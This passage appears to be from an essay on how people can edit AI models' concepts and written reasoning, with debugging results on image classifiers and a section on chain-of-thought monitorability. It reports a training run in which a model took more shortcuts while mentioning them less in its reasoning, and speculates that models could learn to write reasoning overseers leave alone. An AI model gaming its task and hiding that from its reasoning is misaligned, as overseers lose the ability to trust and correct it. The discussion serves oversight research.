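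Six people tried this on two kinds of model and two photograph collections known to contain misleading backgrounds or objects. They only had to mark the concepts that looked irrelevant to the task. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each a small image patch, while the Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 written concepts. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, averaged over the six sessions.

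| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped the model slightly when it had many others to use and hurt it considerably when it had few. After ordinary retraining, the same fault returned through other concepts. In one Post-hoc CBM, for example, "water" and "bamboo" became leading concepts after people had removed other backgrounds. CBDebug gave the best result of the four in every column, but even with the biggest gain, the model was right only about half the time on its worst group. That figure had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions.

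A language model did the marking about as well as the people, with 58.3% and 87.5% on the two Post-hoc CBM tests. With the language model's choices on celebrity faces, CBDebug raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. An overseer who can only correct single cases has no say in whether that trade-off is worth making. Retraining needs access to the model and its training data, which a hospital that buys a finished product is unlikely to have.

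All these tests used classifiers. A written report has no single label to shuffle, so a developer would probably have to apply the method separately to each finding the report mentions.

### When training changes the text but not the behaviour

Making an edit last is riskier when the intermediate step is free-form reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, and the model came to discuss shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them.

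Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that accidentally penalized the model's reasoning. Over the run, vocabulary related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the amount of discussion of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google did not release a model from the penalized run.

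The 61% figure does not measure a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model admitted to, though it is easy to read it that way. If the total also grew by 26%, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

An overseer deleting shortcuts from this reasoning would have found fewer to delete as the problem got worse, so overseers can't treat a falling number of edits as a sign of improvement without also checking the finished work. Using the edits as training data is also risky, because a model rewarded for reasoning that overseers leave alone may learn to write reasoning nobody wants to edit and go on acting as before. Nobody tested this with human edits, but the training pressure on the reasoning would be similar. Google's policy is not to penalise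 what a model writes in its reasoning.

This puts two of the four powers in conflict. If an edit is used only to redo the current case, it puts no training pressure on the written reasoning, but it also has no effect on the next case. Training on the edits might carry the corrections over to later cases, though it could also make the written reasoning a poorer guide to what the model does. Retraining on the model's actions or final answers avoids direct pressure on the written reasoning, but it does not use the person's edit to that reasoning.

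### When the model does not need to write the step

A model may also leave a step unwritten because it can solve the problem without writing it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning looks like when asked. Models did better without written reasoning when their base model was better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

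*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking monitorability to text prediction and wants all leading developers to publish their own figures.

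These studies are about reading the reasoning, but they matter for editing it too. The large models that bypassed edited code traces could probably work out the answer from the code alone. As models need less written reasoning, edits may fail in the same way on more tasks. An editing tool can therefore stop working after a model upgrade, so builders should repeat their tests for every new model.

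The written steps can be wrong without affecting the answer, even when no one is putting pressure on the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Correcting an invalid step may not change the answer, because the answer did not depend on it. The paper also cites a more encouraging result by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they can't solve without written reasoning. Edits should have the most effect on those tasks.

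Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that makes the reasoning preserve more information about the output. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to satisfy. It restored much of what monitors need in models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped models without this damage. However, reasoning can predict the output without causing it, and in that case editing the reasoning would not change the output. The paper does report that consequential reasoning became more common, which is promising for people who want to edit it, but testing edits would show more directly whether they work.

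### Who chooses the concepts

A concept layer avoids some of these problems because the list is fixed and people can check its entries against the input. But whoever writes the list decides what an overseer can see and change. Depending on the system, the list may come from experts, a language model or the developer. Lee and colleagues point out that lists written by experts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

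An overseer needs to see when a model relies on something it shouldn't, but experts naturally list only the concepts that should matter. An ornithologist's list would include beaks and wings but not forests, so a model that relied on forests would have to encode that information in its scores for other concepts. Partly for this reason, Enouen and Galhotra chose models that discover their own concepts. Such models are more likely to learn irrelevant concepts, but these appear on the list, where people can remove them. If hiring software marked down parents who had taken time off, a recruiter would have nothing to veto on a list that included "years of experience" but not "career break". If the company that built the system also wrote the list, an outside overseer should be able to ask for additions.

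The same control can usually strengthen or weaken a concept. A slider that lowers a concept can also raise it, and Steerling-8B can inject the concepts that it suppresses. Strengthening a concept is often useful. Lee and colleagues describe how a tool called Sieve improved a model's code by strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text. But people can also amplify harmful concepts, such as toxicity in Sun and colleagues' chatbot, and Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate or hostile feedback can undermine their retraining.

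Letting people suppress concepts but not amplify them would reduce this risk without removing it. Suppressing "side effects" in a generator of medicine leaflets could do more harm than amplifying most other concepts. The danger also grows with how long an edit lasts and how many people it affects. A radiologist who changes one score affects one report, which she will probably read, whereas a change to the model's weights affects every later patient. Changes to the weights should therefore require a second person's approval, a record of who made them, and a way to undo them.
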